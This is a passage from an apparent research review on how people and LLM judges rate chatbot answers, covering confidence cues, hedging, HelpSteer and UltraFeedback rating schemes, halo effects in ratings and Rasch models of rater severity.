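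In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American participants one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Participants rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose. Many participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which could be a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer itself.

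Among those participants, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence sign. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence sign therefore changed perceived accuracy as much as actual accuracy did, and the researchers found no evidence that its effect differed between right and wrong answers. Both effects are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The small effect of actual accuracy is the more striking result, as people judging a single screenshot rated even the wrong answers above the middle of the scale on average.

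The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their impression of the chatbot again, also on a five-point scale. Ratings fell by 1.85 points on average when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.43 when it was right. This bears on whether raters in the Lasso study missed factual errors or didn't mind them. People evidently do mind errors they know about, although being asked for a new rating straight after the correction may have encouraged them to change it. Trust fell furthest when a wrong answer had come with high confidence, which matches the Model Spec's order and suggests that raters can follow it once they know whether an answer is right.

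### When hedging helps people judge

So far a hedge has looked like a distraction from the facts, but it can also be useful evidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges from a puzzle game. A human player described a piece, and an AI system chose one and reported what it had done. It had chosen correctly only 36 per cent of the time. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the choice was to be right and how confident the system sounded, then said whether they would accept the move. Different groups saw different versions of the system's messages:

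| Message | Perceived correctness | Apparent confidence | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | 85.5 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description of the piece | 67.3 | 85.7 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 56.1 | 58.5 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 61.5 | 56.6 | 60.1% | 50.2% |

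Participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often with the original messages, but accepted twice as many right moves as wrong ones when the messages had precise descriptions and well-placed hedges. About half of the fall in wrong acceptances came from the descriptions, which gave people something to compare with the request, and about half came from the hedges. The hedged messages also lowered perceived correctness, bringing it closer to the true rate of 36 per cent. Participants had become better judges, though the lower ratings alone could be mistaken for a bias against hedging.

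No real system could hedge like this, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges. In the last row of the table, they put hedges where the model's own measured uncertainty was high. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69 per cent) were wrong, hardly more than the 64 per cent of all moves that were wrong. For the 13 hedged moves that were right, acceptance was 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the same moves without hedges, and perceived correctness was 59 instead of 82. Thirteen moves are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that hedging led people to rate correct moves lower.

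Hedges lowered both apparent confidence and perceived correctness, but the precise descriptions lowered perceived correctness by 10 points and left apparent confidence unchanged. Participants could therefore judge the two separately when the message contained a fact to check.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, also found that signs of uncertainty can change people's judgements without improving them. Their 192 participants answered difficult medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong half the time. Shading the words the model was least sure of made participants agree with it more. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer instead made them less confident in their own answers. Neither display reliably made participants more accurate. Because the study tested visual displays, it is only indirect evidence about hedged wording.

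### Is confidence a fair cue to accuracy?

A rater who trusts confident answers more may be using the best evidence available. If a model sounds sure mainly when it is right, its tone is evidence of accuracy, and ignoring it would be a mistake. The raters in the assertiveness experiment could not have known that a hidden instruction had set the tone. Trusting confident answers more might still help them judge ordinary responses accurately.

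The trivia game shows that people can use the cue well. In one version, Marvin expressed certainty only when it was right and doubt only when it was wrong, and players learned the outcome after each question. They made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions, and players made the right choice in 76 per cent of those rounds. Marvin's wording was reliable again in the remaining 30, but players still chose correctly in only 86 per cent of them. Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-scoring fifth of players, so these figures are probably too high for people in general. Raters also lack the players' main advantage, because they do not usually find out afterwards which answers were true.

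How well confident wording predicts accuracy depends on the model. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to answer multiple-choice questions with a marker of confidence. About 15 per cent of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and it was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it did not. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever their wording, so their tone would not have helped a rater judge whether an answer was right. Newer models may do better or worse.

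The rater's language matters too. Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual people were more willing to rely on a doubtful answer in Japanese than on its English translation. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this does not necessarily make Japanese speakers safer from its mistakes. A deduction for hedging estimated from English-speaking raters may therefore be wrong for speakers of other languages.

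How confident an answer sounds cannot replace a factual check, even when it is a reliable cue to accuracy. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions about dates. It states 50 answers plainly, of which 45 are right, and hedges the other 50, of which 30 are right. A rater who looks nothing up gives every plain answer 4 out of 5 for accuracy and every hedged answer 3. These ratings correlate at 0.35 with the truth, which could look like modest success at measuring accuracy. Yet the five wrong plain answers all score higher than the 30 right hedged ones, and the ratings do not distinguish true from false among answers in the same tone.

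## Rating scales with separate attributes

When a single score cannot show whether a response is false, hedged or unhelpful, raters can give several scores instead. NVIDIA collected such ratings on a large scale for its HelpSteer datasets, released between 2023 and 2025 for training reward models. The results show how much information a separate "correctness" score adds to a helpfulness score.

### How the HelpSteer form works

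An annotator reads a prompt and a response, then scores the response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In Wang and colleagues' guidelines for the first dataset, coherence covers consistency and clarity, complexity runs from language a child could follow to that of an expert, and verbosity runs from terse to long-winded. Higher scores are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but neither end of the complexity or verbosity scale is better than the other.

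Each level of a scale has a written description, called an *anchor*, which helps annotators who see the same faults choose the same number. A 3 for correctness allows a small amount of missing information but nothing misleading, while a 2 means the response mixes correct and incorrect information. On a strict reading, a response with even one false claim should score no higher than 2.

The same person fills in all five scales for a response. *HelpSteer* used one annotator per response. *HelpSteer2* used at least three, and two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. It then kept the three sets of scores that agreed most and published their averages.

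This procedure can remove careful ratings as well as careless ones. Suppose two annotators give the plain 1859 answer 4 for helpfulness, while a third looks up the date and gives it 1. Because the scores are so far apart, two more annotators rate the answer. If they also miss the error and give it 4, the three closest scores are all 4, and the average excludes the score from the only annotator who checked the date.

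### What "correctness" includes

The guidelines define correctness in two sentences, only the first of which concerns factual error: "The response is based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes." The second adds that the response "covers everything required in the instruction".

In one example from the annotators' instructions, the prompt gives a passage about blue light and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response just copies the passage's opening sentence. It gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, although copying the sentence added no error. Irrelevant responses get 0 for correctness, even when every claim in them is true.

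Usefulness also affects how much an error counts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives annotators an example about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response names the right winner but the wrong date and city, and the other names the wrong winner but the right date and city. The guidelines rank the first response higher, though it has more errors, because the user asked about the winner. This is a sensible way to choose between responses, but it makes correctness depend on what the user needed.

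The forms for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 also have separate tick boxes for "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing". The first box comes much closer to measuring factual error than the correctness score does, but the published correlations use the scores, not the boxes.

### How closely correctness follows helpfulness

These are the correlations of each attribute with helpfulness in the first two datasets:

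| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |

Correctness and helpfulness share about 89 per cent of their variance in HelpSteer2 (the square of their correlation, 0.943) and 72.7 per cent in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues also predicted helpfulness from all four other attributes together, which explained 73.0 per cent of its variance. Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore added almost nothing to what correctness predicted.

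Some of the unshared 11 per cent must be rating error, because random mistakes on either scale weaken a correlation. A standard formula corrects for this:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

The HelpSteer2 team measured agreement between annotators with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.793 for correctness in the final dataset. Kappa of this kind can serve as an estimate of one annotator's reliability. An average over several annotators is more reliable than one person's score:

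reliability of an average = k × a ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × a)

Here k is the number of annotators and a is the reliability of one of them. With three annotators, both scores have a reliability of about 0.92. Two scales that measured the same thing with independent errors would correlate at about 0.92. The observed correlation is higher, at 0.943, and the corrected value is 0.943 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.03.

No true correlation can exceed 1, so an assumption must be wrong. The reliabilities may be higher than 0.92, although keeping the annotators who agreed most is more likely to have inflated them. A likelier problem is that the formula assumes independent errors, whereas here the same person fills in both scales in one sitting. An annotator who misreads a response may mark it down on both. If the errors on the two scales correlate at q and the true scores at t, then with reliabilities of 0.92:

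observed r = 0.92 × t + 0.08 × q

The observed correlation of 0.943 fits either t = 1 with q at about 0.3, or t = 0.94 with q = 1. Anywhere in this range, the correctness score adds little information to the helpfulness score. The correction does not automatically produce such a close match. When shared errors are ignored, the same steps raise the correlation between coherence and helpfulness only from 0.50 to about 0.62.

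A "true" score in this formula is the average that a very large number of similar annotators would give, so it includes any mistake that nearly all of them share. A corrected value near 1 therefore shows that the two columns of ratings contain nearly the same information, but not that true answers and useful answers are nearly the same set.

### Why the two scores move together

The explanation in *HelpSteer2* is that errors really do determine how useful a response is. Its responses came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent (averaging 3.64 out of 4), so differences in usefulness depended more on factual accuracy. This is plausible for many prompts, since a wrong date is of little use to someone who asked for the date.

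A training experiment with the first dataset gives this view some support. Wang and colleagues trained a model on all the attributes, then trained other versions that each left one out. Leaving out correctness lowered the score on MT Bench, a test of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4, from 7.54 to 6.92, the largest drop for any single attribute. Leaving out helpfulness slightly raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.561 to 0.575. The correctness and helpfulness ratings were therefore not interchangeable in training. However, leaving out verbosity lowered the TruthfulQA score to 0.522, while leaving out correctness lowered it only to 0.547. If the correctness ratings mainly reflected factual accuracy, leaving them out should have lowered the score more than leaving out verbosity did.

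Overlapping definitions would also produce a high correlation. Correctness includes completeness and relevance, which are part of helpfulness. Helpfulness scores also depend on correctness, because the *HelpSteer2* guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines annotators must take all the other scales into account when rating helpfulness. An annotator who follows these instructions perfectly will give correlated scores even if factual errors are rare.

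The rise from 0.85 to 0.94 may have more to do with averaging. For single annotators with a reliability of 0.79, the values that fitted HelpSteer2 (t = 1 and q = 0.29) give an expected correlation of 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.29 = 0.85. This matches the figure for HelpSteer, where one person rated each response, so averaging over three people could account for the whole rise. The exact match is partly luck, since HelpSteer's annotators may have been less reliable than this. Agreement on helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was only 0.47 before the team clarified the guidelines and filtered the ratings.

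The responses in HelpSteer2 also varied more in quality. They came from several models and some human writers, while all the responses in HelpSteer came from one model, and the standard deviation of helpfulness rose from 0.98 to 1.27. A wider range raises a correlation even if the amount of scatter stays the same. If helpfulness had differed from the value predicted by correctness as much as it did in HelpSteer, the wider range alone would have raised the correlation between helpfulness and correctness to about 0.92.

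The remaining explanation is a halo effect, in which an annotator's general impression of a response influences their ratings of its separate attributes. Verbosity's correlation of 0.06 with helpfulness is little evidence against this, because a good impression gives an annotator no reason to rate a response as shorter or longer. Coherence is a better test because a higher rating is a better one, and its correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness suggests that any halo does not affect all the evaluative scales equally. There could still be a strong halo between correctness and helpfulness.

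All these explanations predict a high correlation, so we can't use its size to choose between them. A correlation of 0.94 could come from annotators who check every claim and find false answers useless, or from annotators who check nothing and base both scores on how confident an answer sounds. Only the first group's correctness scores would identify false answers.

### What annotators' justifications add

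Annotators' written reasons are another kind of evidence. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two responses to a prompt, chose the better one and explained why. An LLM then sorted 6,618 of these explanations by topic. It classified 61.4 per cent as discussing correctness or completeness, 63.7 per cent as discussing how informative the responses were, and only 16.0 per cent as discussing how truthful they were.

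These figures fit the overlapping definitions better than the idea that factual errors decide most choices. Most of the comments annotators wrote about correctness, in the broad sense, seem to concern coverage. However, the 16 per cent is not an estimate of how much truth matters, because an annotator comparing two accurate responses has no reason to mention accuracy.

Annotators mentioned assertiveness in 0.3 per cent of their justifications. The researchers take the rarity of comments on style as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But an annotator who misses an error because the answer sounds sure will probably describe the answer as accurate and not mention its tone. The guidelines could even have made such misses more likely, because they told annotators to search the internet when unsure about correctness, and a confident false answer is the kind least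 likely to make them unsure.

Keyword counts are even less certain. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 49.4 per cent of justifications contain a word that the researchers link to correctness, rising to 62.4 per cent for science and mathematics. The list includes "missing", "informative" and "understanding", so it does not isolate factual error. The same paper reports 67.7 per cent for the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference, whereas Wang and colleagues had earlier reported 12.9 per cent using the same list. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on how the words are counted.

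### Which schemes rate expressed uncertainty

None of the HelpSteer datasets has a scale for expressed uncertainty. The confidence box in HelpSteer2 records how sure the annotator is of the correctness score. Hedging appears only in the instructions for choosing between responses. Wang and colleagues tell annotators to prefer a response that expresses uncertainty when the question has no definite answer, and they list this rule under correctness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* has a similar rule. Neither rule covers a question with a definite answer that the model may not know, such as the date of the canal.

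Hedging features more prominently in schemes that use an LLM as the rater. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to score responses from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It describes honesty as knowing what one does and does not know, and expressing uncertainty accordingly. The scoring guide, which *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) reproduce, treats refusals, low stated percentages and words such as "probably" as signs of doubt, and the absence of such signs as confidence.

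Under the guide, a plain right answer to the canal question scores 5, a hedged right answer 4, "I don't know" 3, a hedged wrong answer 2 and a plain wrong answer 1. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks these responses in the same order. Raters using the guide judge whether the hedging was appropriate by whether the answer was right, so even a well-founded hedge lowers a right answer's score by one point.

The score also doesn't show how much a response hedged. A 3 can mean a refusal, a confident answer with minor errors or a hedged answer with serious ones. A 5 can mean a confident, correct answer or a response that makes mistakes but points out precisely where they may be.

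Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores into one to train their reward model, which brings back the problems of a single preference score. A plain false answer loses points for both truthfulness and honesty, so the average counts the same error twice. The reward model trained on these averages predicted human choices in one dataset 65.2 per cent of the time, against 62.0 per cent for a version trained on a single overall score from GPT-4. This suggests that separate scores help, but GPT-4 had scored four responses together on the separate attributes and one at a time for the overall score, so comparing responses may have caused the improvement.

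Later projects keep much of this design. *TCIA* (2025) has an LLM score "uncertainty" and "truthfulness" with separate prompts, but to score uncertainty the LLM must still judge whether the response's confidence matches its correctness. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same honesty guide as *UltraFeedback*.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also scores honesty, but it dropped the original project's instruction telling some models to state their confidence, because expressed doubt could make the judge's scores artificially low. This avoids one source of bias in the scores, but it leaves fewer hedged responses from which a reward model could learn when doubt is appropriate.

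Health rubrics use more specific criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, assigns positive or negative points to each criterion, and a reviewer marks whether a response meets it, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. A rubric in *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) concerns a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. It deducts 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as other antidepressants and awards 7 for discussing the clinical trials while preserving uncertainty about the treatment's effects.

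The writer of such a criterion can decide in advance how much doubt the medical evidence warrants, so the rater does not have to guess from one answer. The criterion compares the response's wording with the evidence, whereas calibration compares the model's expressed confidence with how often it is right. The 7-point criterion also combines two requirements, so a response could fail it by sounding too certain or by leaving out the trials. Some health rubrics have no general criterion for hedging. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), physicians write criteria for each case, and the shared criteria cover safety, use of evidence and communication, among other things, but do not explicitly mention expressed uncertainty.

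| Scheme | Factual error | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer and *HelpSteer2* | Scored together with completeness; HelpSteer2 adds a tick box | No scale |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Scored together with completeness, plus a tick box | No scale; a rule about appropriateness for questions without a definite answer |
| Cui and colleagues | Truthfulness score | Appropriateness, mixed with correctness |
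| *TCIA* | Truthfulness score | Appropriateness, mixed with correctness |
| *InfiMed-ORBIT*, saffron case | Criteria for particular claims | Appropriateness to the medical evidence |
| *ClinConsensus* | Criteria for each case | No shared criterion by name |

None of these schemes has a scale for how much doubt a response expresses, whether or not the doubt is justified. Yang and colleagues' survey of text-generation research discusses criteria such as fluency, coherence and factual truth, but not expressed doubt. It does treat factual truth and the absence of omissions as separate criteria, whereas HelpSteer's correctness score combines them. People can rate the wording alone, as the crowdworkers did for Tao and colleagues.

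## How a general impression spreads across separate ratings

A halo effect could explain the HelpSteer correlations, but so could overlapping definitions, or errors that actually make an answer less useful. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity a century ago, when they began correlating ratings of soldiers and employees.

### Thorndike's officers

During the First World War, US Army officers rated other men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, among other things, and were told to judge each quality independently. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) reported that the correlations between the ratings were "too high and too even". For one set of three raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

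Some raters' correlations were higher. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. This judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with ratings of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Eight judges' ratings of flying ability correlated, on average, at 0.67 with their ratings of general ability as an officer.

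Thorndike needed some idea of the true correlations to call these figures too high. For flying, he cited evidence that it is a highly specialised skill. The similarity of the correlations is a separate clue. Intelligence presumably has much more to do with leadership than with physique, yet the judge's ratings of the cadets' intelligence correlated almost equally with the ratings of both. That would happen if each rating mostly reflected one general opinion of the man.

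Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, describe a strong and a weak version of the halo effect. In the strong version, a general impression changes the rating of a quality even though the rater has all the information needed to judge it separately. In the weak version, the rater relies on the impression because some of that information is missing. Suppose an answer gives the right year for the Suez Canal but is full of spelling mistakes. A rater shows the weak version if they haven't looked up the year and guess that such a sloppy answer is probably wrong. A rater shows the strong version if they have just read the right year in an encyclopedia and still mark the answer down for accuracy. Giving raters a source to check should therefore prevent the weak version but not the strong one. Saal and colleagues note that only an experiment can demonstrate the strong version.

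### Halo error and true correlation

*Halo error* is the part of a correlation between ratings that comes from the raters rather than from the things they rate. Saal and colleagues found researchers measuring it in four ways: by the correlations between scales, by how few underlying factors would account for those correlations, by how little one rater's scores for one person varied across scales, and by whether particular raters favoured particular people. If the good qualities in a set of answers really were correlated, the first three measures would indicate halo even when the raters made no mistakes.

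In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) argued that this confusion of true correlation with rater error was a central problem with halo research as a whole. They called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied studies. They also disputed the traditional beliefs that halo error is common and that it is always harmful. A year earlier, in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, Balzer and Sulsky (1992) had concluded that researchers did not agree on what halo was.

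A small model makes the objection precise. Suppose each rating has three ingredients:

rating = λ × trait + γ × general impression + noise

The general impression belongs to one rater and one response, and it enters all of that rater's scores for the response. If we scale the ratings, the traits and the impression to have a variance of 1, then λ² is the share of a rating's variance that comes from the trait, γ² is the share that comes from the impression, and noise makes up the rest. Let ρ be the true correlation between two traits. The trait parts of the two ratings then contribute λ²ρ to their correlation. The impression is identical in both ratings, so it contributes all of γ². The noise contributes nothing, which leaves

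observed correlation = λ²ρ + γ²

For example, a fuller answer makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong, which could give accuracy and completeness a true correlation of −0.2. If half of each rating's variance comes from the trait (λ² = 0.5) and three tenths from the general impression (γ² = 0.3), the observed correlation is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.3 = 0.2. A researcher who treated the observed correlation as the true one would wrongly conclude that fuller answers tend to be more accurate.

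The observed correlation is one number, and it depends on three unknowns. Very different situations can therefore produce the same 0.2:

| Share from trait (λ²) | Share from impression (γ²) | True correlation (ρ) | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row there is no halo at all.

The formula also explains the evenness that Thorndike noticed. With the weights in the first row, true correlations of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 appear as 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, so the gap between the largest and the smallest shrinks by half. The impression raises all three by the same amount. The gap shrinks because the trait makes up a low share of each rating, and random noise would shrink it too.

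In an experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) found that the observed correlations between ratings depended only weakly on the true correlations between the qualities being rated, so λ² in the formula was small. Participants rated people in sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly those qualities were correlated. Only extreme differences between the sets produced reliable differences in the ratings.

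Ratings affected by halo error can correlate as strongly as the true qualities do, or less strongly. With λ² = 0.5 and γ² = 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.6, and one of 0.9 appears as 0.75. Several studies had reported correlations lower than the true ones, a pattern called "negative halo". *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed two of these studies and supported the explanation that ordinary halo was present but inaccurate ratings had masked it. So even if a researcher knew that factual accuracy and helpfulness truly correlated at 0.9, a lower correlation between the two ratings would not rule out halo.

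One assumption behind the formula, that the impression is unrelated to the traits, is doubtful because a rater's good opinion of an answer usually depends partly on its real merits. With the same weights, this dependence would raise the observed correlation further.

### What averaging removes

Averaging several people's scores tends to cancel out an impression that only one rater has, such as fondness for an answer that mentions a favourite book, but not one that many raters share, such as trust in a confident tone.

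Split γ² into a shared part S and a private part P, and call the variance of the noise E. When n raters each fill in both scales, the correlation between their average scores is

(λ²ρ + S + P ÷ n) ÷ (λ² + S + (P + E) ÷ n)

With the earlier numbers and E = 0.2, the true correlation of −0.2 appears as follows:

| Raters | All impressions private | All impressions shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
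| 3 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 10 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| 100 | −0.19 | 0.25 |

If raters form their general impressions independently, averaging a hundred of them almost recovers the true correlation between the ratings. When they share the same impression, adding raters makes the estimate slightly worse, because averaging removes noise that had weakened the correlation created by that impression. Three raters per response, as in HelpSteer2, would not reveal the negative correlation in either case.

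The assertiveness experiment suggests that crowdworkers share at least some of the general impression. As a group, they found fewer factual errors in assertive responses, which would not happen if their reactions to tone had nothing in common.

LLM judges share even more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two classifiers, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On a test set from HelpSteer2, the LLM judges and one classifier agreed with one another at 0.66 but with the human labels at only 0.31, on a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. Across all the test sets, when this classifier was most confident but differed from the human label, the LLM judges gave the same answer as the classifier 96 per cent of the time. Independent errors would have matched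 about half the time. The human labels contain errors, and the judges may read the rating scale differently from people, so not all of this agreement is shared bias. Still, a panel of such judges provides far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

### Answers shown with the wrong question

An experiment can avoid the objection about true correlation by changing one property while holding another constant. Hosking and colleagues had such a test in their data, though they included it mainly to catch inattentive raters. In some pairs, one response had been written for a different prompt. The same model wrote both responses, so there was no reason to expect more false claims in the mismatched one. The instructions also told raters to judge factual error in absolute terms, regardless of the prompt.

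Raters gave the mismatched response the lower score more than 97 per cent of the time. They rightly marked it down for irrelevance and for misrepresenting the request, and they did not report more repetition, refusals or formatting faults. But they also reported more factual errors and more often said that the response contradicted itself, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters decide early that a response is bad and then expect to find errors in it.

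Raters may have marked some of the factual errors because the prompt changed what the response meant, rather than because of a general impression. "It opened in 1869" is true as an answer about the Suez Canal, but under a question about the Panama Canal, which opened in 1914, a reasonable rater would take "it" to mean Panama and mark the sentence false. Telling raters to judge facts in absolute terms doesn't prevent this, because many responses depend on the prompt for part of their meaning. This explanation works less well for self-contradiction, since a response that is consistent under one question is usually consistent under another.

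The pattern across error types fits the weak version of the halo effect. The raters' poor opinion affected their marks for factual error, which takes effort to check, but not for refusal or repetition, which anyone can see. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, more examples and trained annotators would reduce the problem.

### Rating one criterion at a time

If filling in several scales together causes halo, separating the scales should reduce it. Ito and Kashima (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, using 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for a job application, all short texts written by crowdworkers. Other crowdworkers rated the texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, each task covered a single criterion, and the tasks for different criteria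 appeared on different days. In the other, each task covered all five criteria. Each text received between 74 and 100 ratings per criterion in each condition.

When a person rated a text on all five criteria at once, their ratings of that text became more alike, though the average ratings hardly changed. The variance across the five criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews (37 per cent) and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles (28 per cent).

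Halo probably doesn't account for the whole drop. In the combined task, people also avoided the ends of the scale, and the variance of one person's ratings across different texts fell by 21 per cent for reviews and 11 per cent for profiles. This general caution may explain some of the greater similarity between criteria. People's standards also drift from day to day, which would make ratings from different days differ more even without halo in the combined task. Since nobody knows the true quality of the texts, the experiment can't show which set of ratings was more accurate. Ito and Kashima assumed the separate ratings were, but conceded that a general impression could affect those as well.

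Asking about the five criteria separately also doubled the price, from 5 US cents for a combined task to 10 cents for five single ratings at 2 cents each.

As a cheaper remedy, Ito and Kashima kept the combined ratings and added a term to their statistical model for each rater's impression of each text. With ten raters per review, this raised the correlation between the model's estimates of a review's general quality and the average of the separate ratings from 0.31 to 0.54. For profiles it made little difference (0.74 without the term and 0.72 with it), and the results for individual criteria were mixed. The term can capture only impressions that raters don't share. If all raters overrate a text because it sounds confident, the model's estimate of its quality will still be too high.

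### Severity and the Rasch model

Educational testing has a standard way to correct for *rater severity*, a rater's tendency to score low or high across the board. The *many-facet Rasch model* treats a rating as a series of steps up the scale and describes the odds of taking each one. If P(k) is the probability that a response gets a score of k on some scale, then

log(P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

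Here θ is the quality of the response, α is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of getting a high score on that scale, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. If one rater's α is one unit higher than another's, the first rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 37 per cent of the second's. The model estimates all these quantities together, so a response does not get a lower quality estimate just because its raters were strict.

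A Rasch model gives each response a single θ, however many scales the raters fill in. Suppose a form has two equally difficult scales, accuracy and directness, each from 1 to 5. A rater gives the plain 1859 answer 1 for accuracy and 5 for directness, and the hedged 1869 answer 5 for accuracy and 1 for directness. When the same raters score every response on every scale, the model estimates θ from the total score alone. Both totals are 6, so both answers get the same θ, and the model predicts a score of 3 on each scale for both. The model still corrects for rater severity as intended, but θ cannot separate factual error from hedging any better than a preference score can.

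The model assumes a single property from the start, so this isn't a flaw in it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies the model to hate speech, with ten questions all meant to measure degrees of hatefulness. The paper explains that the Rasch tradition treats poorly fitting data as information about the questions, the raters or the property itself, and not as a reason to adjust the model. In the canal example, that information is in the *residuals*, the differences between the ratings and what the model expects. They are −2 and +2 for the first answer and +2 and −2 for the second, so they show the distinction between the answers that θ doesn't capture.

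In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that residuals can differ sharply between scales. They fitted the model to 8 people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries, and separately to ratings by 17 LLM judges. Each summary had scores for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Consistency means agreement with the source article, and is the closest of the four to factual accuracy. For the LLM judges, residuals were larger than the group's median in 75 per cent of the consistency rating tasks but only 35 per cent of the coherence tasks. For the human raters, the figures were 51 and 57 per cent. A single number for quality described the LLM judges' consistency scores least well. Large residuals can come from disagreement between judges, so they don't prove that the judges assessed factual accuracy separately.

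Fitting the Rasch model to each scale separately would give one θ for accuracy and another for directness. This would correct for severity on each scale, but an impression that raters share would still affect both estimates. Researchers also cannot subtract halo rater by rater, as they do with severity. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) reports a laboratory study in which a rater's halo on one occasion only weakly predicted the same rater's halo on another. The correlation between occasions was about 0.2 when the behaviour being rated changed. Models with separate factors for traits and methods are an alternative, but they need more than one method of measurement.

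### Halo in LLM judges

When language models rate text, their scores for separate criteria also move together. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four LLM judges from 2023 and 2024 for an overall preference and for preferences on five criteria. Across the evaluated models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. The instructions had not told the judges to weight style above the other criteria.

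A correlation of 0.999 could mean either that style determined the overall preference or that the overall preference determined the style score. Feuer and colleagues also provided better evidence of cause by editing responses. Changing one important fact in each response lowered the benchmark score by 13 per cent, while rewriting the responses in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the sarcasm affects every sentence and the false claim only one. Even so, 13 per cent is a small loss for answers that are wrong on an important point. Current judges are much more capable and may weight such errors differently.

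*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that newer LLM judges also gave similar scores across criteria, even when a response was objectively weaker on some of them. This was clearest when they scored creative writing on several scales.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) is the most thorough measurement so far. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 essays in Portuguese on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 219 points more than the strictest for the same essays, although their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56).

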